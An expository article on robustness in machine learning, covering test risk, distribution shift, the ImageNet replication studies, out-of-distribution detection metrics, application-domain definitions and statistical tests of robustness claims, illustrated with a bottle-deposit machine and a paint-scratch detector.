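# Robustness as retained performance: out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial inputs and distribution shift

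## Models, performance and the assumption that use resembles testing

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Developers test a model under stated conditions, but people then use it under different ones. Robustness is, roughly, how well the model maintains its performance under those different conditions.

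Suppose a supermarket installs a machine that takes back empty drinks containers and pays out the deposit. A camera photographs each container, and a model classifies it as a glass bottle, a plastic bottle or a can. The manufacturer tested the model on 5,000 photographs kept out of training, and it classified 98% correctly. In the first month, a customer puts in a steel thermos flask, which belongs to none of these classes, and the machine pays out for a can. Then someone discovers that sticking a certain printed pattern on a glass bottle, worth 8 cents, makes the model classify it as a plastic bottle, worth 25 cents. In spring, a technician replaces the broken camera with a newer one whose pictures are slightly bluer. Accuracy drops to 91%, and the shop takes weeks to notice.

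### Classifiers, loss and risk

The model in the machine is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x (here a photograph) and returns one label from a fixed list. It returns a label even when the photograph shows something not on the list, such as a thermos flask. A loss function ℓ grades its answers by assigning a number to each pair of given answer and right answer. The usual choice is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

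Zero-one loss is convenient because it treats all mistakes alike, but some mistakes are often worse than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A false alarm then has a loss of 2,000 and a missed fire a loss of 3,000,000, so calling the brigade minimises expected loss whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000 the threshold is 1 in 5,000, so what counts as good performance differs between the two owners even if the alarm and the fires are the same.

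Now suppose that inputs and their right answers arrive in pairs (X, Y) from some probability distribution P. The risk of the model is its expected loss, the average over everything P could produce:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) comes from P.

Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the certification body TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, write the same quantity as an integral:

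R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx.

The longer form, where L is again the loss, separates p(x), how often each input occurs, from p(y | x), how likely each answer is to be the right one for that input. Either can change while the model stays the same. Under zero-one loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer and accuracy is one minus the risk, so 98% accuracy corresponds to a risk of 0.02.

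### What a test score estimates

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody has the whole of P. Developers have only a finite number of examples with known answers. They fit the model on some of these, the training set, using an algorithm that adjusts f until its loss on those examples is low. That loss is a poor guide to the risk. Seldin illustrates this with a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. It makes no errors on the training set, because the example most similar to each photograph is the photograph itself, but its risk on new photographs is rarely zero.

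So developers hold back a test set, which plays no part in training, and take the average loss there:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Generalisation is performance on data that the model did not learn from. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that, for a fixed classifier, measuring it on a test set is ordinary estimation of a mean, as in an opinion poll. With n independent test examples, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the test error rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). For the deposit machine's 5,000 photographs, the chance that the test understated the error rate by two percentage points or more is therefore under 2%.

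The bound holds for a single model fixed before testing. If the manufacturer had trained twenty models and kept whichever did best on the same 5,000 photographs, the bound would be twenty times larger, about 37%, and would offer little reassurance. Seldin insists that whether data is a test set depends on how people use it rather than on its name. The standard remedy is to choose between candidates using a third set of data, the validation set, and leave the test set alone until the end.

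Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that are sufficient for inferring a model's risk from its test score. The test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are plenty of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. A developer can collect enough test data and keep them out of model development. It is harder to ensure that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test this directly. They treat the i.i.d. requirement as a guideline for collecting data that strictly limits the population for which the estimate is valid.

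### When use differs from the test

Even where all these conditions hold, they connect the score only to the population behind the test. Getting from there to the supermarket takes a further premise: that the containers customers bring in, as photographed by the camera in the machine, come from that same distribution. Write P for the distribution behind the test and Q for the one in use. Then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

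The algebra is trivial, but it shows where a test can help. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of R_P(f) but no information about the bracketed term. With the new camera that term is 0.07, which five million photographs from the old camera would not have revealed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same-distribution assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks. According to that text, low risk on the old distribution implies low risk on a new one only when some relation ties the two together. *Dive into Deep Learning* says "we would be dead in the water" without any such assumption.

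The assumption that use resembles testing can fail even when nobody has done anything wrong. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, gives the example of car photographs. A collection made over a short period may well satisfy the assumption, but one that spans decades will not, because cars change. Seldin adds a less obvious case, in which using the model's predictions changes what it is trying to predict. A program predicts congestion on a network link from past traffic, operators reroute traffic in response, and the predictions are no longer accurate.

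The best-known measurement of how large the bracket is when people try hard to keep it at zero uses ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, from canoes to laptops. Researchers have compared image classifiers on it for more than a decade. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that made it famous. The dataset has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers usually test on the validation images because the official test labels are not public. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on ImageNet remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

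Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set of 10,000 images by following the original recipe as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website with similar upload dates and gave crowd workers the same labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tested, well beyond the sampling error of about one point for a set that size. The best model went from 83% to 72%. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking of models barely changed. If years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder than the originals, meaning that P and Q differed despite their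 care.

Part of that difference was an artefact of how the replicators had matched the two sets, using a human-derived measure of image quality. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in this measure had biased the match. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction weakens the result and changes the explanation of how the new images came to be harder, but it doesn't restore the assumption, because the models still scored 11 points lower on those images.

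The assumption fails even within ImageNet. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the class "canoe" contains mainly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the images are not independent samples.

A subtler problem is that a test set from the same source as the training set cannot expose errors that both contain. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. They then rescored existing models, accepting any label that fitted a noticeable object in the picture. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 had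 learned some of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, and that the old test had counted those as correct.

### Judging an alarm

Since the assumption will sometimes fail, developers often add a detector, a second rule that flags unusual inputs. A detector computes a score s(x) for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Two rates describe its performance. The true-alarm rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of deviant inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

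Accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector when deviant inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is deviant, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has since become a standard measure. The curve plots the true-alarm rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen deviant input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

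Suppose three normal bottles score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two odd objects score 0.5 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair an odd object with a bottle. The odd object scores higher in five of these pairs, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which can be an advantage. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on handwritten digits and fed it random noise. On average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. But its probabilities for real digits tended to be higher, so a detector that flagged low-probability predictions reached an AUROC of 0.90.

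In principle, the best possible score for detecting deviant inputs is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is among deviant inputs than among normal ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that no other score gives a higher true-alarm rate at any given false-alarm rate. But using it would require knowing what the deviant inputs will look like, and a developer who knew that could have included such inputs in the training set.

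A weakness of AUROC is that it averages over thresholds, while a working detector uses only one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticised the field for paying so little attention to the threshold. Many benchmarks, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), now report both AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of deviant inputs. When deviant inputs are rare, even a detector that scores well on these measures can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the deposit machine's detector catches 95% of odd objects with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and ten of every 10,000 items are odd. It will catch nine or ten of them and also stop about 500 ordinary bottles, so roughly one alarm in fifty is real.

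Published detectors can do far worse than that. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited systems that look for unusual events in surveillance video, where an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 is normal. At the threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous frames, they raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour on footage from the same dataset used for calibration. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so nearly three in four set off a false alarm. On footage from other datasets the median rose to 32,456, about 90% of all frames, which is no better than flagging 90% of frames at random. Like the models they are meant to protect, these detectors depend on the assumption that use resembles testing.

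The deposit machine's 98% was a sound estimate of its accuracy for the containers and camera in the test. But accuracy does not apply to the thermos flask, because no label is right for it. Whoever made the sticker searched for a bottle that the model would get wrong instead of picking one at random. The new camera altered every picture a little, including those the model still gets right. It is therefore unclear what calling the model robust would mean.

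## The application domain

A model's application domain is the set of stated conditions in which it should work. A deviation is a departure from those conditions, so nobody can identify one until the conditions are written down. The new camera in the deposit machine lowered accuracy by seven points, but whether it counts as a deviation depends on the manufacturer's specification. If the specification named the old camera model, the new camera is a deviation. If it asked only for a colour camera above a certain resolution, the bluer pictures are within the application domain, and the model performs less well on that part of it.

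### A definition in three parts

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the European Union's draft AI Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that developers should state these conditions precisely enough for other people to draw random test cases. They imagine a kitchen knife developed like a machine-learning model. Its purpose is cutting vegetables, and its makers trained it on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use it squeezes crooked cucumbers instead of cutting them, and outside the kitchen it mostly fails. "Cutting vegetables" is too vague to have a failure rate. People could measure the chance that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private European household, and that chance would probably be different in a commercial kitchen or in China.

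Nobody can write a formula for the probability of every photograph a factory camera might take. Nessler and colleagues therefore proposed describing, in words, a process that yields one random example at a time. Schweighofer and colleagues developed this into the Stochastic Application Domain Definition ("stochastic" means involving chance), which has three parts. The first describes how the data arise and where people will use the system. The second lists the technical requirements on inputs, such as camera settings and resolution. The third is a rule for drawing independent examples from everything the first two parts allow.

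Their example is a system that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts. The parts come from one type of machine, which several companies in Austria use. The technical requirements cover the size and colour of the parts and the resolution of the photographs. From these, a company that owns such a machine can tell whether the detector is suitable in principle for its parts. But it can't interpret the advertised accuracy without knowing how often each kind of part appeared in the test. The sampling rule sets those frequencies, and the resulting probability distribution over inputs is the reference distribution, written p(x) in the formula for risk.

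### How the sampling rule changes the score

Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. Under simple random sampling, every part produced has the same chance of selection, so the expected score is

accuracy = 0.8 × (accuracy on blue) + 0.2 × (accuracy on red).

If 80% of the test parts are blue, a detector that judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly scores 80%. The alternative is stratified sampling, in which the tester draws a set number of parts from each group. With equal numbers of each colour, both weights are 0.5 and perfect results on blue parts contribute only 50 points, so a detector that scores 80% must be right on at least 60% of the red ones.

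| Accuracy on blue parts | Accuracy on red parts | Score under random sampling | Score under balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 92% | 80% |
| 60% | 100% | 68% | 80% |

The last row shows a drawback of balanced sampling, because that detector also scores 80% on the balanced test but misclassifies almost a third of the parts the factory produces. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that equal weights may be undesirable when red parts are very rare or when there are many classes. A factory manager who wants to know how many parts the detector will misclassify needs the random sample, while a customer who buys only red parts needs to know the accuracy on red parts.

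Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example in which the mix of inputs decides whether a product passes. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives 90.7%, and both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results to match this ratio. But this assumes that cats and dogs are photographed in proportion to their numbers, and a street camera would probably photograph more dogs than cats. If nine in ten of the animals it photographs are dogs, the right figure is 86% and the product misses its target.

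Weighting also lets a tester sample from one distribution and estimate performance on another. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more often from critical regions if they adjust the performance measure and can justify the adjustment mathematically. In a test of 1,000 parts, random sampling yields about 200 red parts and balanced sampling yields 500. If the true accuracy on red parts is 60%, the standard error of the estimate falls from 3.5 points to 2.2. The tester can then combine the results for the two colours with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to estimate accuracy in production. The weights now determine the reference distribution, so the definition has to include them.

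Visiting every factory is expensive, so a tester might use cluster sampling: picking a few factories at random and inspecting everything they make in a given period. In multistage sampling, the tester picks factories, then days, then individual parts. Parts from one factory on one day tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 from all over Austria. Any significance test of the score has to allow for this.

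### Training data, test sets and other "domains"

The application domain differs from the distribution of the training data, though the two are easy to confuse. Developers may build a training set in whatever way improves the model, for instance by adding extra red parts or hand-picking difficult cases. Nessler and colleagues consider this legitimate and call it a fallacy that a representative training set guarantees a fair model. Wiesbrock wants training data to be complete and representative as well, because imbalanced data lead to systematic distortions. These views are compatible, since representative training data may well help, but only a test on the application domain can establish whether they did.

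According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), two standards documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) instead define "typical" inputs as known inputs from the system's training. A developer can therefore make atypical inputs typical by training on them, even though this does not change the application domain.

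A test set is a finite sample from the application domain, ideally discarded after use. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because nobody could rule out that information about them would leak into training. They want testers to draw a fresh sample after training has finished, which testers can do from a written sampling rule but not from a folder of approved images.

Automated driving has a related concept, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, such as weather, region, road type and time of day. The ODD of a shuttle bus might be dry roads in one town, in daylight. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the concept to aviation and defines it through data rather than driving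 scenarios.

An ODD of this kind sets boundaries but doesn't specify how often situations within them occur. Wiesbrock points out that testers often divide an ODD into classes of situation and then cover the combinations evenly, which gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. He proposes assigning a probability to every class. For automatic trains, he models track types, signals and weather, along with the dependencies between them, such as the absence of tight curves on high-speed lines. Testers can then draw situations from the model according to their probability, which is useful when they cannot easily sample real ones. However, any error in the assumed probabilities carries over into the score. Wiesbrock recommends splitting the classes until the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but concedes that with realistic resources hardly anyone can do this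 systematically.

In standard 24029-2, which deals with mathematical proofs of robustness, ISO/IEC (2023) defines "domain" on its own as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network", described by attributes of the environment. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a requirement that more than 70% of the face is visible. The definition has no sampling rule, and proofs don't need one. A proof that a picture of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees covers every angle in that range, however rarely it occurs. But an average score depends on how often each input occurs, so nobody could tell from the set of admissible parts alone whether the detector in the first row of the table scores 80% or 50%.

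The draft of the next part of the standard, 24029-3 on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), does cover proportions. It gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers. If 80% of the actual speakers are male, its performance may differ, and the draft treats this as a question of out-of-distribution robustness even though each speaker belongs to the domain. This makes the domain much more like a reference distribution than a set. A proposal for another standard, ISO/IEC's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*, acknowledges that the many uses of "domain" across standards could cause confusion.

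### Rare and unfamiliar inputs

A rare input can lie well inside the application domain. The draft of 24029-3 gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Technical terms borrowed from English are unusual among German words, but they belong to the language, so the system should recognise them. Austrian German lies outside the domain. In the three-part definition, the description of the data and the technical requirements determine whether an input belongs to the domain, and the sampling rule determines how often it occurs. A low probability therefore does not by itself put an input outside the stated conditions, and a detector that relies on low probability to identify inputs outside the domain can wrongly flag rare inputs that belong to it.

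Rare inputs also have little effect on a test score. If one metal part in 10,000 has a certain kind of smear, a random test of 5,000 parts has a 61% chance of including none. A detector that fails on every smeared part could pass without anyone cheating. If smeared parts matter, developers need a separate minimum requirement for them, and testers have to seek them out.

An input may also differ from the training data without being a deviation. Schweighofer and colleagues list several mistakes from their audits, including training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when people will use it all over Europe. An input from Portugal may be unlike anything in that training data, but it is in the stated domain, so the model is supposed to handle it. A test that followed a Europe-wide sampling rule could have revealed a failure there in advance. Conversely, a green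 part would still be a deviation for the scratch detector even if the developers had included green parts in the training data, because the definition admits only red and blue ones.

When the inputs in use start to look different from those in the test, it can be hard to tell whether the application domain has shifted or the developers had only ever seen part of it. Schweighofer and colleagues list this among the difficult questions for future work on certification.

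### Domains drawn to pass the test

The makers of the detector that fails on every red part can raise its accuracy from 80% to 100%, without changing the model, by restricting the application domain to blue parts. This is honest if they make the restriction clear to buyers, who can then send the red parts to a human inspector. But a buyer who sees only the 100% figure will not know that it leaves out a fifth of production.

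If developers could redraw the domain's boundary after seeing the results, they could make any model pass by declaring each failure outside it. The draft of 24029-3 allows developers to adjust domain definitions during design and development, which is reasonable because early definitions are partly guesswork. But the definition must be final before anyone draws the test sample, and a reader must be able to decide whether an input belongs to the domain without knowing how the model handled it.

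The three-part definition itself allows a narrow domain. Schweighofer and colleagues rely on other parts of the audit to prevent one, deriving the minimum performance requirements from the business case, legal obligations and a risk assessment. For example, a detector for blue parts only would make a poor business case in a factory that also paints parts red. The law provides less protection against narrow domains. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness depends on the intended use and the environment, and that the AI Act sets only general objectives for it, without metrics or thresholds. They also argue that overly generic standards would leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. One simple safeguard would be to publish the accuracy together with the share of real inputs that the domain covers.

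### When informed readers disagree

Two competent people can interpret a written definition differently. Suppose it covers photographs taken "under normal factory lighting". One tester excludes the night shift, when half the lamps are off, and the other includes it. The night shift makes 30% of the parts, and the detector is right on 95% of parts in full light and 70% in dim light. The first tester therefore reports 95% and the second 87.5%. If the minimum requirement is 90%, the detector passes the first test and fails the second.

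Schweighofer and colleagues accept that even careful wording leaves some room for interpretation. They therefore use an "average informed user", modelled on the average consumer in product liability law, and define the true application domain as the aggregate of what reasonably informed users take the text to mean. This rules out eccentric readings, but it works less well when informed readers are evenly split. If half of them include the night shift, pooling their interpretations gives a domain in which 15% of the parts come from the night shift. The detector is about 91% accurate on this pooled domain, so it passes, but none of the readers had that domain in mind. Rewriting the sentence about lighting would be a better solution.

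The second ImageNet test set suggests that people who carefully follow the same definition can still collect very different samples. Its builders followed the original procedure and still got harder images. A certification body could check for this by asking two teams to sample independently from the same definition and comparing the scores.

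## Robustness as retained performance

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as "retention of a certain level of performance under deviations from the application domain". These deviations include out-of-distribution inputs such as the thermos flask, adversarial inputs such as the bottle with the sticker, and distribution shifts such as the new camera. Whether the deposit machine is robust under this definition depends on the accuracy required and on which deviations count. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 91% when the technician changed the camera, and somebody has to choose the minimum acceptable accuracy to determine whether 91% is enough. Somebody also has to choose the deviations, since a machine that copes with a new camera may still fail in a dark shop.

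### Target, modifier, range and tolerance

People usually apply the word "robust" to a single thing, such as a coffee machine that generally works. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the concept in machine learning, argue that such a claim is incomplete until someone specifies four things. The target is whatever should stay stable, for example accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, for example the camera. The claim also needs a range of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance, which is the largest change in the target that is still acceptable. (Freiesleben and Grote call the range a "domain", but it has nothing to do with an application domain.) Their formula is:

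for every m in D: d(T, T given do(M = m)) ≤ α.

T is the target, M the modifier, D the range, α the tolerance, and d the distance between two values of the target. For the deposit machine, T is the accuracy of 98%, D contains only the new camera, and d is the difference in percentage points, here 7. The machine is robust to the new camera with a tolerance of 10 points but not with a tolerance of 5. Freiesleben and Grote expect the tolerance to depend on how the model is used. It should be smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

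The "do" comes from research on causality. It means that somebody sets the modifier to m and leaves everything else alone, rather than looking at cases where it happens to be m. Suppose a supermarket chain installs the new cameras only in its busiest shops, where customers put in more crushed bottles. Anyone comparing these shops with the others would blame the camera for errors that the crushed bottles caused. A technician could avoid this by photographing the same containers with both cameras. The claim can be true even if nobody makes the change, because a model is robust if its accuracy would stay within the tolerance if somebody did.

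The formula is very general. The target could be a single prediction or the explanation of a prediction, and the modifier could be the training algorithm. The white paper's definition is narrower, with performance as the target and the conditions of use as the modifier. In the notation for risk, where P is the distribution behind the test and Q the one in use, it becomes:

for every Q in the range: R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ α.

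Unlike the original formula, this version counts only losses in performance. Under the original, if a better camera raised accuracy from 90% to 98%, the distance would be 8 points, and the model would fail a tolerance of 5 points even though it had improved.

Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish testing robustness from improving it, using the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images. Comparing its accuracy across X-ray devices tests a fixed model. If accuracy varies too much, developers can retrain the model on images with altered backgrounds, but this produces a different model, and the earlier test results no longer apply to it.

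### Rival definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines robustness more ambitiously. According to Tamponi and colleagues, its technical report 24029-1, which the EU has adopted, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". The ISO/IEC draft of 24029-3 repeats the phrase but treats it as a general goal. It requires developers to describe the intended domain, list the perturbations they expect and set thresholds before testing. A developer who follows the draft therefore makes a limited claim, much like Freiesleben and Grote's.

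The draft also applies the word "robustness" to conditions inside the application domain. A speech recogniser may have to cope with a cheap microphone or people talking in the background, and ISO/IEC call its performance in these conditions "in-domain robustness". If the stated conditions include such recordings, the white paper's definition does not treat them as deviations, so errors on them are part of ordinary performance. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the ISO/IEC usage has a practical advantage when noisy recordings are rare, because it leads developers to test them separately.

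Another common definition is that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. Tamponi and colleagues consider this intuition reasonable but too abstract to use, because it doesn't specify which changes are small, which outputs matter or how stable they should be. The definition also doesn't require the outputs to be correct. A scratch on a metal part may alter only a few dozen pixels of a photograph, but the scratch detector should change its answer. The deposit machine's answers should stay the same with the new camera, even though it alters every pixel. A model can also be stable but consistently wrong. The ISO/IEC draft uses a separate word, "stability", for output that doesn't vary under specified perturbations.

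The small-change definition is more useful when developers know which changes don't affect the correct answer. Tamponi and colleagues mention work measuring a text classifier's "maximal safe radius", the distance within which word substitutions never alter its prediction. The radius is precise, but it reflects good performance only if the original prediction was right and the substitutions preserve the meaning that matters for the label.

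The most practical rival comes from auditing. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tie every robustness claim to a named system, a required behaviour with an acceptance criterion, and stated conditions. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a given severity. Passing that test is not evidence that the classifier stays accurate on foggy images. Owotogbe and colleagues drew their requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. This is evidence that practitioners agree with the requirements, but not that the requirements improve audits, because the researchers had not yet tried them in practice.

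Their account differs from Freiesleben and Grote's in two useful ways. First, it can apply to a whole system, including the software around the model. If an update to the deposit machine made it compress photographs too heavily, the machine would make more mistakes even though the model had not changed. Second, the criterion can be a minimum level of performance instead of a maximum change in performance, and this choice can change whether a system counts as robust.

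### Floors, drops and expected losses

Suppose two models sort containers, and the same change of camera reduces the accuracy of both. Model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and model B's falls from 88% to 84%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 95% | 88% |
| Accuracy after the change | 85% | 84% |
| Floor of 85% | passes | fails |
| Permitted drop of 5 points | fails (10 points) | passes (4 points) |
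| Share of accuracy retained | 89% | 95% |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +4 points |

A floor is a fixed level that performance must not fall below. This is the most natural reading of "a certain level of performance", and it fits the white paper's minimum performance requirements. A permitted drop limits how far performance may fall from the model's starting level. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, base their definition on Freiesleben and Grote's but require that performance not fall "below the permitted tolerance level", which sounds like a floor. For any one model, a floor can be converted into a permitted drop, and vice versa. A floor of 85% lets model A fall 10 points from 95% and model B fall 3 points from 88%, so a floor is more lenient towards models that start out more accurate.

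Another measure in the table is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. Ben Braiek and Khomh call this the robustness score. A value near one means the model has kept most of its accuracy.

Effective robustness compares a model with what people would expect from its original accuracy. Researchers test many models before and after a shift and fit a curve β, where β(a) is the accuracy after the shift that is typical of models with accuracy a before it. The effective robustness of a model is then

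ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies before and after. Suppose models typically lose 8 points when the camera changes, so that β(a) = a − 8 points. Model A should then reach 87% and gets 85%, which gives −2. Model B should reach 80% and gets 84%, which gives +4. The result depends on the models behind the curve, and a different collection could change the sign.

Ben Braiek and Khomh pair this with relative robustness, which is how much an attempt to improve a model raises its accuracy after the shift. Suppose the developers retrain model A, and its accuracy rises to 98% before the change of camera and 88% after it. Its relative robustness is +3 points, but β now predicts 90% after the change, so its effective robustness is still −2 points. Retraining made the model more accurate under both conditions but no less sensitive to the change of camera.

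Model B looks more robust than model A on every measure in the table except the floor, but is less accurate both before and after the change. A supermarket that expects to use only these two cameras should buy model A. The size of the drop matters more to someone who doubts that the list of changes is complete, because a model that lost 10 points when the picture became slightly bluer might lose more with another camera. But this is a guess about an untested condition, and model B could be the one that fails.

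When the range contains several conditions, developers also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model is 94% accurate in two kinds of lighting, 93% and 92% accurate in two others, and 62% accurate under coloured lamps. Its average accuracy of 87% passes a floor of 85%, but its worst-case accuracy of 62% is far below it. Freiesleben and Grote's definition uses the worst case, since it must hold "for every m". Benchmarks often use averages instead. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that averages a classifier's errors over many kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, scaled by the errors of an older model, AlexNet.

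As with the blue and red parts, the average depends on the weights. If only one shop in a hundred has coloured lamps, and the other kinds of lighting are equally common, the weighted average is about 93%. This is a fair figure for the whole chain, but the result in shops with coloured lamps is still 62%. The worst case needs no weights, but it depends heavily on the list of conditions, because adding a condition can lower it but never raise it. For the same model, a developer who tests fifty conditions will probably report a lower worst case than one who tests five.

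### Testing against a requirement

All these accuracies are estimates from samples, so a model can clear a floor by luck. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that must be at least 90% accurate and gets 94 of 100 test cases right. To see how convincing this is, they use a binomial test, which starts from the assumption that the model isn't good enough. If its true accuracy were exactly 90%, the probability of getting at least 94 right would be

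p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), summed over k = 94 to 100,

which is 0.117. C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are right. By the usual convention, testers reject the assumption only if p is below 0.05, so the model has not yet shown that it meets the requirement. With 188 right out of 200, the observed accuracy is still 94% but p falls to 0.032, and the model passes.

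An adequate model can still fail such a test. With 200 cases, a model needs at least 188 right answers to pass, and one whose true accuracy is 94% would fail about 42% of the time. The test protects buyers from poor models more than it protects developers from failing by chance, but developers can reduce that risk by paying for a larger sample.

Testing a robustness claim requires test cases from the changed conditions. If the claim permits a certain drop in performance, testers need two samples, one from before the change and one from after it, and verifying a small drop takes many test cases. Suppose testers measure model B's accuracy as 88% on 1,000 photographs from the old camera and 84% on 1,000 from the new one. The drop of 4 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the data are compatible with a true drop of 6.5 points. To show with 95% confidence that the drop is no more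 than 5 points, they would need about 6,500 photographs from each camera. Photographing the same containers with both cameras would reduce that number, because the model gives most containers the same verdict both times.

Testing more conditions makes a model more likely to pass at least one test by chance. If a model is exactly 90% accurate in each of ten conditions, and testers accept a 5% risk of error in each test, the chance that it passes at least one is up to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, giving 0.5% each. Developers need it if they want to advertise the individual conditions that their model passed. The correction is unnecessary if the model has to pass all ten tests to be certified, because a model that falls short in one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing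 the test for that condition.

### Generalisation, extrapolation and uncertainty

Generalisation usually means performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data, so it involves no change for a model to withstand. Out-of-distribution generalisation is closer to robustness, but Freiesleben and Grote object that the term leaves open which distributions the model should generalise to and how much performance it may lose. A claim that specified both would be a robustness claim.

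Extrapolation is prediction outside the region that the training data cover. A model trained to estimate the weight of bottles between 10 and 30 centimetres tall extrapolates when it is given a 45-centimetre bottle. Robustness can fail without any extrapolation. If the scratch detector works well on blue parts and badly on red ones, its accuracy falls when the factory starts making more red parts, even though every part looks like those in the training data. Freiesleben and Grote add that extrapolation assumes a fixed relation between inputs and right answers, while a robustness claim can also cover changes in that relation. They conclude that extrapolation is at most a special case of robustness. This seems slightly too strong, because they also say that a model may have to extrapolate to rare inputs from an unchanged distribution.

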